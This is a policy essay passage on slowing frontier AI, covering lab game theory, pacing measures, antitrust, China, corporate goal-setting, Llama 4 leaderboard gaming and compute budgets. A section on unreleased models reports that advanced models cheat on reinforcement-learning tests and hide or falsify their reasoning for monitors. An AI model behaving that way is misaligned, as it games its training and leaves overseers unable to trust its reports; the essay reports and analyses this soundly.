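In November, Amodei called for legislation with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he described stopping or pausing AI as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Two months before Amodei's first essay, Hassabis proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modelled it on FINRA, the private, industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the plan. At first, labs would voluntarily share new models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would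 have to pass them before deployment in the United States. Most board members would be independent. If the dangers grew, the body could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown.

Hassabis was still running DeepMind when he published this plan. Less than two months later, his successor said that nothing matters except being at the frontier. Their views are less opposed than they sound, because a lab that wants to keep its rank falls behind if it slows down alone, but not if its rivals slow down too.

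### When a lab that wants only the frontier would agree

Imagine two equally capable labs agree to slow down for a year. If only one lab breaks the agreement, it will finish the year six months ahead. The table shows lab A's lead over lab B, in months. Lab B's lead is the same number with the opposite sign.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 0 | −6 |
| **A races** | +6 | 0 |

If A wants only to be at the frontier, which it defines as being no more than three months behind, it is content with every outcome except −6. It has nothing to gain by cheating, because when B slows down, A is at the frontier either way. So A will accept the slowdown and keep to it if it can check that B is doing the same. If it can't check, it will race to avoid falling too far behind, and B will race for the same reason. In June, Anthropic made an offer that fits this pattern, saying it expected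 to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

A lab that wants to be first has a reason to cheat. Racing gives it +6 instead of 0 if B slows down, and 0 instead of −6 if B races. Proof that B is keeping the agreement only makes cheating more tempting. Such a lab will cooperate only if cheating is likely to backfire. Let *q* be the probability that inspectors catch a cheat, and suppose that a regulator then suspends the lab's training for long enough to leave it three months behind. A lab that cheats can expect a lead of

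6(1 − *q*) − 3*q* = 6 − 9*q* months,

which is negative if *q* is more than two-thirds. Kavukcuoglu's two statements therefore have different implications. Good inspections might be enough for a lab that wants to be at the frontier, as he said in September, but a lab that wants to reach AGI first, as he said in November, would also need to fear a penalty.

Axios called the labs' situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would rather cooperate than fight, but each does better by fighting, whatever the other does. Labs that care only about rank do not face this dilemma, because racing together and slowing together both leave them at 0. They might go along with a slowdown but have no reason to work for it, so the push has to come from people who want something besides rank. Labs that also care about the danger can face the dilemma. If each lab considers the danger from every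 racing lab, itself included, as bad as losing two months of lead, both would rather slow together (0) than race together (−4). Yet A still does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 0 if B slows down, and −4 instead of −8 if B races.

Real labs are also rarely equally advanced. A joint slowdown benefits a leader that expects its rivals to overtake it and hurts a lab that is catching up. If every lab had agreed in September 2026 to preserve the existing order, Google would have stayed tenth on the public ranking instead of climbing to third by late November.

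### What exactly would slow down

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) distinguishes limits on inputs such as compute, safety gates that a lab must pass before it develops a model further, and speed limits on progress itself. Leicht thinks a lasting policy would need all three.

A lab that cares only about rank should favour speed limits when it is ahead and safety gates when it is behind. Suppose that lab A scores 65 on a capability index, lab B scores 60, and both gain two points a month. A speed limit of one point a month keeps them five points apart. A safety gate at 67 stops A after one month, and B reaches it two and a half months later. If A needs longer than that to satisfy the testers, it loses its lead.

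Limits on compute are the easiest to measure, but Leicht thinks labs could easily game them. A lab that finds more efficient training methods can also keep advancing with the same number of chips. A limit on the speed of progress avoids this problem, but regulators need a reliable way to measure it.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested one. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that labs compare how well their models predict text. If a model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*th token of a text before seeing it, its perplexity over *N* tokens is

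exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements, although competitors can see from them where the company stands, because he thought shared safety measures were more urgent.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity is a good candidate for one such measure. He also quotes a commentator from the evaluation group METR who doubts that it is exactly right for pacing, but prefers it to compute because so much of the acceleration comes from efficiency. But perplexity describes only the base model, so it leaves out the later reinforcement learning responsible for much of the recent progress. If regulators limited only perplexity, labs would have a reason to put more effort into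 that later training.

### Models that staff do not want to release

Releasing models to the public more slowly would not necessarily slow the frontier. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which Axios published in November. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. More capable models get better at cheating on the tests used in reinforcement learning. According to these sources, the most advanced models also sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account of it for the people monitoring them.

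The staff disagree about what to do. Some think researchers can fix these faults. Some would keep future frontier models inside the companies, which could still sell products and services based on them. Others want the companies to stop training new models. Many who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

Keeping a model inside the company protects the public from misuse by customers, but it doesn't stop the lab from using the model to build a stronger one. Anthropic disclosed in August that its staff were heavily using an unreleased "Model 2" for coding, agentic work and generating data, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model can also do harm outside the company, as happened at Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping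 a model internal doesn't make it safe." So inspectors would have to examine the models that labs train and use, as Amodei proposes, not only those they sell.

Researchers' doubts matter even to a lab that cares only about the frontier, because it needs those researchers to stay at the frontier. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. An investor in the company told her that chief executives must prioritise safety to keep the best people. If enough researchers would otherwise leave, slowing down could be a lab's best way to keep its rank.

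But this pressure has limits. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and, in posts quoted by Fortune (2026), accused it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Several of his colleagues endorsed his concerns but stayed. People can be seriously worried about a lab and still work there, especially if they fear that a less careful one would take its place.

### Stopping altogether

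One researcher told Mills that if models become smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Many existing safety methods would then stop working, and tests would be least reliable when they were most needed. Anyone who takes this literally has a reason to reject slower development as well as racing, because slowing down only postpones the day when a lab builds a model that can deceive its testers.

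Amodei argues that slowing the frontier would give researchers extra time to make later models safer. Today's models already cheat and deceive, so researchers can study these faults before models are capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But he thinks stopping altogether would deprive people of great benefits and let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. Leicht adds that halting progress and resuming it later in a worse position would be a blunder.

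Whether pacing is enough depends largely on whether safety methods developed on today's models will still work on much stronger ones. If they will, an extra year to develop them is valuable. If they won't, labs should stop before they reach the dangerous level, but nobody yet knows where that level is or how many more models labs could safely train first. People who want to stop now can point out that this uncertainty favours stopping early.

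A stop would be even harder to arrange than a slowdown. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic risks from technology, called on all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead recalls that tens of thousands of people signed and no lab paused. A lasting stop would probably need a treaty that included the United States and China, capped the size of training runs and required tracking of AI chips to catch violations.

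### Would it entrench the leaders?

When the labs' employees asked for help with slowing down, critics accused them of trying to shape regulation in their favour. Siegler, writing in August, mentioned the cynical view that the leaders were trying to stop others from catching up, and wondered whether they had simply run short of compute or wanted to control their spending. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He argues that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

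A proposal can help Anthropic and still be right, but outsiders have good reason to look at whom the rules would restrain. Hassabis's tests would apply only to models that reached a certain level on regularly updated benchmarks. A small company with a weak model would be exempt, but it would face the full cost of testing just as it became a threat to the leaders. A slowdown that bound only the leaders, by contrast, would give everyone else time to catch up. The leaders would be most secure under rules that made it hard for others to reach the frontier but let existing labs keep improving their private models.

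Another doubt about Hassabis's FINRA model is that the firms FINRA polices also pay for it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, cites the consultancy SLCG on FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA labelled none in the first year it had that power, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. The independent board majority Hassabis proposes might help, but the AI body would still depend on the labs' money. In the same article, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who now runs research at the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, wanted a precise plan for making testing compulsory and independent audits of whether labs had met the standards. The political philosopher Hélène Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would take the decision about pace away from the industry through a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments.

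### Promises that nobody can check

Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators would restrain a lab that had invited them in. Banks tolerate resident supervisors because governments insist on them and can impose heavy fines. He argues that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's employees for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there, and that one who earns as much as they do will probably depend on the same funders. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal. Amodei can reply that he also wants governments to require evaluators at every lab. That would answer the objection about enforcement, but the evaluators would still need funding from people with no stake in the labs.

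A binding agreement between the labs might also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and courts usually condemn such agreements without asking whether they do any good. Felstead cites a case in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument. Felstead points out that features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties, would also help to prove an illegal agreement. If every lab decided for itself whether to pause, the legal risk would be small, but none could rely on the others to pause.

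Congress could remove this problem by requiring labs to stop when their models reached specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Such a law is also the best reply to a complaint collected in The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. A lab can stop alone, and OpenAI briefly paused some of its work in August and again in the autumn. But OpenAI's restraint did not commit its main rival, Anthropic, which said in August that it would not need a pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

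### China

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, and many American officials and labs fear that slowing down would give them the lead. In July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Kahn describes as almost equal to the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The release surprised people who had thought the American lead was larger.

Kimi K3 can also support the case for slowing down. Many observers suspected that Moonshot had trained it partly on the outputs of American models. If so, part of China's progress depends on what American labs release, and slower releases would slow Chinese developers too. Slower releases would not hold back a developer that had found its own methods, or a government building a military model, which would not need to pass an American test.

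Amodei would restrict China's access to advanced chips to hold it back while the American labs use some of their lead to be careful. Mowshowitz, who is often more critical of Anthropic's plans, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Leicht expects American politicians to constrain AI soon whether or not they have a deal with China.

The chip restrictions make Amodei's third step harder, though. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for China to catch up. An agreement that preserved everyone's place would therefore leave China, like the lab that is behind, in second place for good. China has already called for a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*. It might still join an agreement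 for fear of an accident, since a swarm of agents that took over the internet would damage Chinese computers too. If that fear isn't enough, the United States would have to offer something in return, and access to advanced chips is the concession Amodei least wants to make.

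## Whether one goal works better than several

People who want to slow the frontier and people who want to reserve compute for science both want a lab to weigh other goals against its capability ranking. Defenders of one overriding goal reply that large companies are bad at balancing several goals and do better with one. Economists and psychologists have debated this for decades, mostly about ordinary businesses.

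### Jensen's single measure

In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function* (2001), the Harvard economist Michael Jensen argued against asking managers to serve customers, employees, suppliers and shareholders all at once, because managers who have to maximise several things have no way to choose between them. Suppose a manager has to maximise both profit and market share. To decide on a price cut that would raise market share but lower profit, she needs to know how much profit a point of market share is worth, and nobody has told her. Jensen thought such managers would be confused, and that they would be hard to hold to account because they could defend almost any decision by pointing to whichever aim it served.

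The executives of a frontier lab have to weigh their goals against each other whenever someone asks them for chips. If they care about capability, safety and science, they need some idea of how much capability they would give up for a given gain in safety before they can decide whether to test a model for another month. If they have never discussed that tradeoff, the decision will probably depend on who is most persuasive in the meeting.

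This argument doesn't support making the frontier a sole objective, though Brin might welcome it. Jensen wanted one measure for weighing things against each other, and a company with such a measure can still care about many things. He proposed the company's total long-run market value, and pointed out that a company can't maximise this while mistreating its customers or staff. He thought more market share was worth having only until it cost more than it brought in. He would presumably have said the same about a place on a capability index, which makes the frontier a means to long-run value.

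Jensen knew that market value leaves out harm to outsiders, and he left it to governments to deal with that harm. An AI lab that accepts his argument for a single goal may still want a measure other than market value.

A constrained objective also answers his objection, since managers who respect a fixed safety limit don't have to measure safety and capability on the same scale. They are left without an option only if no model can meet the limit.

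### Dividing 100 units of compute

An invented example shows how far a single measure can be from a single output. A lab has 100 units of compute to divide between capability, *c*, and other work, *s*, such as safety research and science. It values the result at

10√*c* + 10√*s*.

The square roots represent diminishing returns, since the hundredth unit spent on anything usually helps less than the first. The lab has one measure, as Jensen demanded, but it does best with an even split, which yields 141, compared with 100 if it puts everything into capability.

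Now suppose that capability counts three times as much, so that the lab values 30√*c* + 10√*s*.

| Capability / other work | Equal weights | Capability counts triple |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 141 | 283 |
| 80 / 20 | 134 | 313 |
| 90 / 10 | 126 | 316 |
| 100 / 0 | 100 | 300 |

The best split is now 90 to 10, but the lab loses only about 5% by putting everything into capability. In general, if capability counts *w* times as much as other work, a lab that pursues nothing else gets

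*w* / √(*w*² + 1)

of the best possible result, which is 71% when *w* is 1, 95% when it is 3 and 99.5% when it is 10. So the more capability matters, the less a lab loses by ignoring everything else.

A defender of a single overriding goal can add that weighing goals against each other wastes resources. If a lab with two aims loses ten of its 100 units to quarrels and delays, and splits the other 90 as well as it can (81 to 9), it gets 300, the same as a lab with one goal. If the two aims had equal weights, quarrels would have to waste half the compute before a single goal did as well. Whether a lab should adopt a single goal therefore depends on how unequally it values its aims and how badly it makes decisions. Having a single output doesn't end the quarrels either, as Google found when Gemini's project leaders neglected coding.

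The square roots favour other work because they make its first few units very valuable. If each unit of other work always added one point, the lab would do best to put all 100 units into capability, where even the last unit adds 1.5 points. Someone who thinks a lab should do no science of its own must believe, roughly, that the first chip used for science is worth less than the last one used for the flagship model.

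So far, a lab that ignores other work gets a slightly worse result. It could lose much more if spending too little on that work risks disaster. Suppose that capability counts triple, and that a lab spending fewer than 20 units on other work, mainly safety, runs some risk of losing everything. The best safe split is then 80 to 20 instead of 90 to 10. It yields 313, only 1% less than 90 to 10, so the lab should choose it if the risk of disaster is more than about 1%. If a disaster would also do ten times as much damage to other people, and the lab counts that damage, a risk of 0.1% is enough to justify the safe split.

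A lab could reach the same split without a minimum by raising the weight of other work from 10 to 15. But the split would change whenever the lab changed how much it valued capability. If a rival announced a launch and the lab decided that capability was worth twice as much, other work would drop to about 6 units. A fixed minimum would keep it at 20, and this stability is the main advantage of a constrained objective when managers are under pressure.

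Nobody knows where the real minimum is. In this example a lab loses little by being cautious, since it could reserve 30 units to be sure and still get 306, more than it would get from capability alone. A real lab could lose much more. Units of compute are also a poor measure of safety, because a lab can use 20 of them on tests that find nothing.

### Work that is hard to measure

The example assumes that whoever divides the compute can judge the results of both kinds of work. In practice, a lab's rank is much easier to see than good safety work, whose only result may be that an accident doesn't happen. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when one part of a job is easier to measure than another. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder,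 while opponents expect them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to drill the basic skills on the test.

In the model, a worker has two useful tasks, and the employer can measure only one of them. A bonus for that task makes her work harder at it, partly by taking attention away from the other. Let *v*₁ be what an extra hour on the measured task is worth to the employer and *v*₂ what an hour on the unmeasured task is worth. Let *k* be the number of hours the worker takes from the unmeasured task for each hour she adds to the measured one. If the employer's measurements are exact, the best bonus per hour is

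*b* = *v*₁ − *k* *v*₂.

Suppose an hour spent raising a model's test scores is worth $100 and an hour looking for hidden faults is worth $80. If each extra hour on scores takes half an hour from the search for faults, the best bonus for an hour on scores is $60. If it takes a full hour, the best bonus is $20. If it takes a full hour and looking for faults is worth $120 an hour, the best bonus is −$20, so the employer should discourage work on scores even though that work is valuable.

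Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an unmeasured task so important that the whole job is worthless without it. The employer should then pay a fixed wage and no bonus. To prove this, they assume that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus and don't much mind how they divide it among tasks, which is probably true of many researchers. The model also fits some business practices. McDonald's and Burger King typically gave the managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit reward for sales or profits, while franchisees kept at least 90% of their sales after royalties. A franchisee who lets the restaurant run down loses part of her own investment, so she has a reason to look after it that an employed manager lacks.

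Promotion, a larger share of the chips or a founder's attention can draw effort just as well as money. A lab that says "nothing matters except the frontier" promises all of these to people who raise its rank. So if a lab can't measure its safety work, it should be careful about rewarding rank strongly, even if it values rank highly.

It could instead give the two kinds of work to different people. In the model, an employer does best to put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong rewards, and the rest into another. Google did something a little like this when it put Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind and moved Hassabis towards science and long-term strategy. But both kinds of work still need chips, and somebody more senior has to divide them. If the board judges that person by Google's rank, they have an incentive to favour the work that raises it at the expense of the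 other.

Limits can also substitute for rewards. Holmstrom and Milgrom found that the harder an employee's main work is to measure, the more an employer should restrict their side activities. By the same reasoning, a lab that can't tell which safety research deserves a bonus can still forbid anyone from taking the safety team's chips.

### The dispute over narrow goals

The main finding from psychologists' experiments on goals favours narrow ones. Across hundreds of experiments, people with specific, difficult goals did better than people told simply to do their best. Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who led much of this research, concluded that performance rises with a goal's difficulty as long as people are committed to the goal, can reach it and have no conflicting goals.

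Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009), in *Goals Gone Wild*, accepted that goals are powerful but argued that researchers and managers had largely ignored the harm goals do. In one experiment they describe, students proofread a paragraph with grammatical errors and blatant content errors. Students who were only trying to do their best were more likely to correct both kinds than students with an explicit goal to correct one kind. In another experiment, people with a specific, difficult goal were more likely to lie about how well they had done, especially if they had narrowly missed it.

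A second goal doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When researchers gave people hard goals for both quantity and quality in a stock-picking task, they sacrificed quality to meet the quantity goal. This supports Jensen's worry about multiple aims. It also suggests that a lab can't protect safety just by adding it to a list of targets, because people with two hard targets tend to chase the one that is easier to measure.

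Some of the business failures in this literature began with goals set relative to competitors. In 1976 the chairman of Continental Illinois, an American bank, announced that within five years the bank would lend as much as any other. It bought risky loans from smaller banks to reach that goal, and the government eventually had to rescue it. In 2002 General Motors had 28.2% of the American market for cars and light trucks and set a target of 29%, a number its executives wore on pins. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez and colleagues report that the company then expanded its interest-free loans and lost money on the cars it sold.

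That article was a reply to Locke and Latham, who had accused the critics of relying largely on anecdotes and, as quoted by CBS News, advised them to "abandon their roles as reporters with an axe to grind". Locke and Latham also asked whether the experiment on lying was a typical finding. Ordóñez and colleagues agreed that it was not, but thought this was because few experiments on goals had given people a chance to cheat. Latham and Locke (2009), in *Science and Ethics*, then returned to the dispute over what should count as evidence against setting goals.

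Locke and Latham were right that the business cases are weak evidence. The cases were picked after they had ended badly, and a fair test would also count the companies that set bold targets and did well. General Motors had many other troubles that could also explain its failure. The experiments are better evidence because they compare people with and without a goal, though a task like proofreading a paragraph is very different from running a research lab for a year.

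But the typical result may be the wrong test, because a lab could gain from a narrow goal in most months and still end up worse off overall. Ordóñez and colleagues point out that one large harm can outweigh many benefits, as in the compute example once disaster became possible.

The two sides agree that people doing complex work should have learning goals, such as finding out why a method fails, instead of performance goals, such as reaching a certain score. Locke and Latham recommend this, and in a simulation of air traffic control, a performance goal interfered with learning the job. Training a frontier model is surely complex enough for the advice to apply. A chief executive can want the lab to lead and still ask its researchers to find out why the last training run fell short, without giving them a rank to reach by a deadline.

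Jensen wanted companies to use a single measure of value to make decisions, but he agreed with the critics about targets. Two years after he argued for the single measure, he argued that companies encourage lying and cheating when they tie rewards to reaching a goal.

### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

"Being at the frontier" is too vague to be a target of this kind until somebody picks a ranking. In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that the aim of Meta's Llama 3 models had been to make open-source AI competitive, and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead" (quoted in Willison, 2025). At the time, journalists and labs watched LMArena's Chatbot Arena more closely than any other ranking.

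Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. LMArena turns the votes into scores using a method that resembles chess ratings. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model that leads another by *D* points should win a share of their contests equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 10 points about 51%.

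When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for one of the models, Maverick, just below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its announcement, which Willison reproduced, attributed the score to "an experimental chat version". Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers discovered this was not the version Meta had released. Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and it fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted for the style of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. The released version came 32nd, according to a user quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

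In a statement posted by Willison, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to please human voters. In early 2026 LeCun went further, telling the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. He had barely been involved with the language models since the first Llama, so his account of the team's methods may be second-hand. He also said that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group.

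Meta's team produced a better score rather than a better model, so someone who believes in the single goal can fairly say that the team failed to pursue it. Zuckerberg's anger suggests that he agreed. But the people who prepare a launch know that their chief executive wants to lead and that outsiders will use a score to judge whether he does. The more strongly he insists on leading, the more tempted they are to raise the score directly.

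### How much can a lab gain by picking its best score?

Meta had also tested many other versions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In a sample of contests they collected themselves, they found that Meta had 27 unreleased versions on the main leaderboard shortly before it launched Llama 4, while Google had 10. A lab could test all these versions privately and publish only the score of the one it released.

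This helps a lab even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on which visitors vote, so some versions will score too high by luck. If the standard deviation of this random error is σ points, the best of ten versions will score about 1.5σ too high on average, and the best of 27 about 2σ too high. With a σ of 10 points, a lab with 27 versions would gain about 20 points, equivalent to winning 53% of its contests against an equal.

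Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between those. In a simulation, they found much larger gains from private testing, but they report conflicting figures, with about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another.

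In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objects that the simulated gains depend on how much the scores vary, and that the researchers chose that figure arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that a lab testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would shrink to nothing as new votes came in. It also notes that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlap, and says that its policy, published in March 2024, lets any provider test as many versions as LMArena's system can handle. It did promise to mark scores as provisional after a lab has tested more than ten versions at once.

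Both sides have a stake in the dispute, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and LMArena needs people to trust its rankings. LMArena is probably right about luck, since margins of error of roughly 20 points could easily produce a 17-point gap between identical copies, and new votes would correct it. But even a temporary gain can help a lab that wants headlines during launch week.

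If a lab tests 27 versions that really differ and releases the one that visitors like best, more votes will confirm that they like it. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps labs find their best models. But these models are the best at pleasing the people who vote on Chatbot Arena, and the Llama 4 episode showed how much that can depend on style. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response did not address the point he found most interesting, that private testing encourages companies to game the system.

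A lab can also train its models on the Arena's data. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model with different proportions of this data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge instead of human voters. The gains may therefore not carry over to the leaderboard itself, but the experiment still shows that a lab can greatly raise a model's score on one test without making the model much better in general.

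The pressure to do this is greatest when the leaders are close. In November 2024 Google took first place on Chatbot Arena on the 14th, lost it to OpenAI on the 20th and regained it with another version on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think a company could hardly respond that quickly unless it was testing several versions at once. A lab that cared only about rank would have had reason to treat even one day out of first place as a failure.

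"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommends that LMArena publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to perhaps three private versions at a time. This would prevent labs from hiding their unlucky scores, but not from training models to suit the voters. To find out whether a model has really improved, a lab also needs tests that its developers can't see in advance, run by people whose careers don't depend on the result.

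## How the goal moves computing power and people inside large firms

A lab can raise a leaderboard score in a few weeks by tuning a model to please the people who vote on it. To make its models better in general, it has to give some teams more chips and people, which usually leaves fewer for other teams.

### What a lab runs short of

Compute is the easiest shortage to measure. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five labs were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's superintelligence lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures for Google and Meta could easily be wrong by a third, because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between the lab, cloud customers and everything else.

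OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. When the total grows that fast, a company can sideline a team without taking anything away from it. Suppose a robotics team had a fifth of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2024, or about 77,000 H100s. If it kept them all but got no new ones, its share a year later would be about 4%. It could still run the same experiments, but it would fall behind if its field needed larger models each year. An outsider who watched only for announced cuts or cancelled projects would miss the change.

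Labs can expand their computing power more easily than their supply of experienced people. Few researchers have led the training of a frontier model, and buying more chips doesn't give a chief executive more time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Human attention had become the bottleneck, so employees were building tools to keep track of the agents, and hiring managers were putting more weight on judgement and autonomy than on technical expertise.

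The finding is plausible, although Anthropic sells these agents and benefits from reports of how much they do. It also affects the argument for a single goal. When a researcher can start ten projects in a morning, choosing the right ones matters more than it used to. A clear goal saves a lot of meetings, but a badly chosen one would also spread through the company faster.

### How managers move them

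Managers can change a team's compute quota in a day and change it back the next week. A reorganisation is slower, because it changes who sets the quotas. The new managers need time to learn the work, and some of the old ones leave.

Pay mainly influences people who have other offers. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites a DeepMind engineer who said Google had given some staff large retention and equity bonuses, and had earlier improved pay when Meta was making aggressive offers to researchers.

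Publication rules affect what researchers choose to work on. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. Such a delay keeps ideas from competitors, but researchers build their reputations on published work, so it also makes the job less attractive to some of the people a lab most wants to keep.

A release deadline can limit how much compute a lab puts into a model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI used less compute for the final training of GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Using more would have taken longer, and market pressure probably kept OpenAI from waiting. If that is right, competition made OpenAI release the model sooner than it would have if its only goal had been to make the model as capable as possible.

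### Where the compute goes

The most detailed public breakdown is Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which relies on press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference (running finished models for users). It also reported $1 billion for research compute, which was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumes the period was two years and counts the full $2 billion, bringing the total for research and training to $5 billion.

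Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training in 2025, $2.7 billion on inference, and another $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. There is no equally detailed breakdown for OpenAI, but Epoch AI's September update reports that OpenAI used about half its 2025 compute for research and training and half for inference. It also reports that the roughly $50 billion OpenAI had committed for 2026 was about triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025.

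| | Research and training | Inference | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |

These figures are rough. Those for 2024 include a forecast for the last quarter, and they probably leave out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. Even so, OpenAI's spending on research and training rose by more than half in a year, while its inference spending more than quadrupled. A lab that pursues only the frontier might accept this because revenue from users funds the next model, even though the chips used for inference aren't available for training at the same time.

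Both companies have since grown enormously. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure (You, *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*), or about 60% of its $16.8 billion in revenue (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's share prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan. That will make the split between research and inference harder to interpret, since an agent that writes training code for Anthropic uses chips in much the same way as one that writes code for a customer.

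The companies have also made plans that they can't easily reverse. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reports that OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that its compute would cost about $600 billion, and had raised the figure to $856 billion by July. A company with bills like these needs its revenue to keep growing, even if it wants that revenue only so that it can stay at the frontier.

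### Most research compute goes to experiments

OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of models it released. The other $4.5 billion paid for smaller experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. The largest final run was probably GPT-4.5's, which would have cost about $375 million if OpenAI used 65,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip-hour, values near the middle of Epoch AI's ranges.

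Two Chinese developers show a similar pattern. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses documents from the companies' share offerings to estimate that final runs took 23% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, compared with just under 10% at OpenAI. If followers can skip the leaders' failed experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their spending. This is true of MiniMax, which Anthropic has accused of distilling Claude on a large scale, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Estimates for three companies, all with wide margins of error, are too few to show how much a fast follower saves.

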